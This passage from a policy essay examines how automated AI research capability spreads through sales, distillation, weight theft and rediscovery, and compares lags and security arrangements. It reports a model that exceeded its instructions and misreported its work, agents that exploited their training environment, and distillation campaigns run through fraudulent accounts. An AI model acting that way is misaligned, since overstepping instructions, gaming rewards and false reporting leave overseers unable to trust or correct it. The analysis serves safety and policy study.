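By contrast, the prospect of customers seems to have made OpenAI more careful with GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Customers could also keep using GPT-6 Astra, so cancelling the update was much easier than withdrawing a product would have been. This suggests that selling can make a developer more careful before a release but more reluctant to act afterwards.

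The training pauses didn't force either company to withdraw a product, which probably made them easier to accept. They were still expensive, and a company under pressure might look for a cheaper repair. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes a scenario in which Anthropic pauses with a two-month lead, loses perhaps $2 billion a day in market value, and has its staff choose the cheapest fixes available. The scenario is speculative, but a cheap fix that removes the warning signs but not the fault would be especially dangerous in a system that builds its own successor.

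Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced its delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily end a model's use inside the company. If OpenAI had never meant to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, it would have had no release to cancel, and its staff would have had to decide whether a model that exceeded its instructions and misreported its work was safe enough to help with their research.

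## How far research capability spreads under each arrangement

A developer that switches off a faulty automated researcher can't stop another company from building a similar one. Others can buy the ability to automate AI research from the developer, distil it from the answers its service gives, steal the model weights or the methods used to make them, or work out the same methods independently.

| Route | What gets out | If the developer keeps the system private | If it rents the system out |
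|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Use of the system, but not the weights | Closed | Open, within the seller's terms |
| Distillation | An imitation of some of its abilities | Mostly closed | Open, though the seller can ban accounts |
| Theft | The weights or the methods | Open | Open |
| Independent rediscovery | The same methods, found again | Open | Open, and probably faster |

Private use nearly rules out distillation because outsiders have no outputs to train on. It does much less to prevent theft and rediscovery. Renting the system out can speed up rediscovery, since customers can use the rented agents to work on problems the seller has already solved.

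### Copying a model through its answers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest distillation campaign the company has measured, which it attributes to Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. Each request included the same instruction, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. The operators saved that reasoning and used it to train Qwen. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, or about 1.6 million a day.

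According to Anthropic, Alibaba also used Claude in its own AI research, to help develop reinforcement learning environments for training its models and to advance its work on model design. If this is right, Alibaba obtained both a partial copy of Claude and automated help with its research from a company that doesn't sell to China.

The company gained access to Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000, the traffic moved to another group. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) had already accused three other Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, using it as a reward model for training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release.

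These figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the dispute. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, treats Anthropic's earlier counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a letter to Congress on 12 February (Computer Weekly, *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*), and three American security agencies named six Chinese companies in September (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). China has rejected the claims.

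How much the copying helped is harder to establish. The agencies' advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. SCSP, more cautiously, recognises real engineering progress in China and points out that benchmark scores can't separate that progress from gains from distillation. The difference matters to a seller deciding whether to restrict its service, because restrictions would do little to slow a rival that is mostly making its own discoveries.

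Banning accounts also does not stop all distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers buy records of other people's conversations, held through legitimate accounts. The AI company may see nothing unusual in those conversations because the customers were doing ordinary work.

### How far behind the open models are

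Open-weight models provide a rough measure of how long an ability takes to become available to anyone with the hardware. Researchers calculate this lag by finding the earliest closed model that performed as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases.

Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on a general index of ability. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two leading Chinese models on hacking alone and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent figures.

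| Measured by | What the test covers | Lag | When published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months | October 2025 |
| Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months | May 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months | Mid-2026 |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

The later estimates put open-weight models further behind, but they come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap is growing. None of the tests measures AI research itself. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so the general index is the nearest substitute.

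All these figures probably understate the lag behind the models that leading developers use in-house. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, uses it for research, and releases it in April. If an open-weight model matches it in August, the measured lag is four months, but the developer has had that capability for seven months and may already have a better model. The Anthropic model that finished training in July 2026 was still unreleased in November, so a comparison of released models would not have included it.

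If the leading developers kept their best models private, the measured lag between open-weight models and the best models on sale would become less accurate. Open-weight models would catch up with the last models sold, and the measured lag would fall to zero however far ahead the private systems were.

Even among released models, a lag in months doesn't show how far open models are behind the best one. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two, although some of the outside companies that host open models may run them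 badly and make the gap look larger.

The lag between closed and open-weight models can overstate a leader's head start, because makers of open-weight models also have unreleased systems and the leader's closest rival is usually another closed developer. The lag is therefore a poor guide to how long a leader could safely pause, but a better guide to how soon a company with little money and no safety staff could have a comparable system.

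### Guarding one project or several

Stealing the weights removes the lag at once. In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson consider whether merging the Western AI projects would make theft less likely. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to protect. It would also have more money than any of the separate projects, and probably better help from government security agencies.

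On the other hand, a single merged project would be a more valuable target, so a foreign government might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weak points, such as employees and buildings, also increase with size, so a large enough project could have more of them than several small ones combined. Separate projects could also become more secure without merging if the government protected them or required them to improve their security.

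Suppose each of five projects has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A single project would then be safer even if extra attackers raised its chance to 30%. But this comparison overstates the single project's advantage, because a thief who robbed the weakest of the five would get a worse model than the single project's. The five risks might also be linked, for example if every project used the same faulty software. One attack could then succeed against all five, but years with no losses would be more common than the calculation assumes.

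Hadshar and Davidson don't know which arrangement would have its weights stolen less often. They think merging would do more to keep weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive after a merger. Stopping less capable thieves would still reduce alignment risk somewhat, because fewer organisations could run and alter the model without its developer's precautions.

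Renting out a system could also make its weights harder to protect, because a seller with millions of customers may have to run copies in more data centres and secure every site. A private developer with a very large automated workforce could have the same problem.

Research methods can spread even if a lab keeps the finished system off the market, because an employee can take them out of the lab in a few files. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

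### Capability without the safety work

Suppose a company with good engineers, plenty of chips and no safety team rents an automated researcher to design a reinforcement-learning programme for its own agents. A few months later, those agents can run experiments unaided. The seller may have spent a year learning to recognise agents that cheat during this kind of training, but the service doesn't include the seller's tests and monitors. OpenAI had rewarded some of its own agents for exploiting their environment, and found out only because it reviewed the training run. A company that didn't review its training runs could make the same mistake and then let those agents build its next model.

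Companies furthest behind have the most to gain from renting, because the seller's agents are much better than their own. They may also have less safety experience than a rival that developed its own agents, and faster progress leaves them less time to acquire it.

Distillation has a similar effect. Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse don't carry over to a distilled model, and that such a model can help someone gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even if the exchanges it was trained on contained little about either. These claims are about misuse and don't address whether distillation makes a model more likely to have aims of its own. A model trained on Claude's answers might pick up some of Claude's good habits along with its skills.

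Wider access also helps safety researchers. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires model weights, and that a provider can't change or withdraw a model once researchers have downloaded it. Researchers can therefore repeat an experiment on exactly the same system a year later. Access to the weights and training data also seems to have helped the successful teams in Anthropic's auditing experiment.

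A careless builder can get most of what it needs from a research service's answers, but a safety researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does needs to look inside it, which the service doesn't allow. Rented agents can still help her by running experiments on an open-weight model, and a model that is several months old is good enough for many questions. But to study a fault that appears only in the newest systems, she would need access to the developer's internal models. Kokotajlo's proposal would give her that access without the developer selling the service.

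### Full access for some customers

Sellers can try to keep the benefits of selling by giving vetted customers the full system and everyone else a restricted one. OpenAI said in September 2026 that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities, Axios reported. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic was stricter and withheld Claude Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public entirely. It says it has seen no attempts to distil either model, whereas seven Chinese labs have targeted its publicly available models since February. That is encouraging, although Anthropic can only count the attempts it detects.

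Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, is weak evidence that filters on a model's public version can also slow the spread of an ability. In tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of writing software exploits, against 76% for the leading American models with their safeguards switched off. K3 does much better on general benchmarks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, which lacked advanced hacking because Anthropic's filters had blocked it. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable. But Moonshot might instead have put less effort into hacking, and K3 is only one model.

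Requests for AI research would be harder to filter than requests for hacking tools. A request for a working browser exploit is fairly easy to recognise, but a request to speed up a training script could come from a hospital or from a company building a rival to Claude. Anthropic had this problem in biology, where its filters couldn't identify a user's intent from a technical question. It concluded that it could safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. The same reasoning suggests that a seller of automated researchers should decide which customers to trust before it screens individual requests.

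But distillers have learned to exploit that kind of trust. Anthropic said in February that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups. Attackers also steal access keys from real customers. A seller could investigate a hundred laboratories thoroughly and watch how they used the system, but it couldn't do that for a million customers.

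Vetting could keep impostors out and also give buyers a commercial reason to do safety work. A seller might rent the full system to another AI developer only if outside evaluators could inspect the models that developer built with it. The developer wouldn't have this incentive if the seller kept the system private or sold it without conditions. A strong rival with good agents of its own would probably refuse these terms, but a weaker developer, which is most likely to need the inspection, might accept.

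Tiers also lose their value once a comparable open-weight model appears. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of advanced models leaves out open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If Epoch AI's latest figure holds, a seller that restricts a new hacking ability has about six or seven months before people it would never have approved can download a model with a similar one. Vetted users have that long to find the system's faults and prepare for its wider use.
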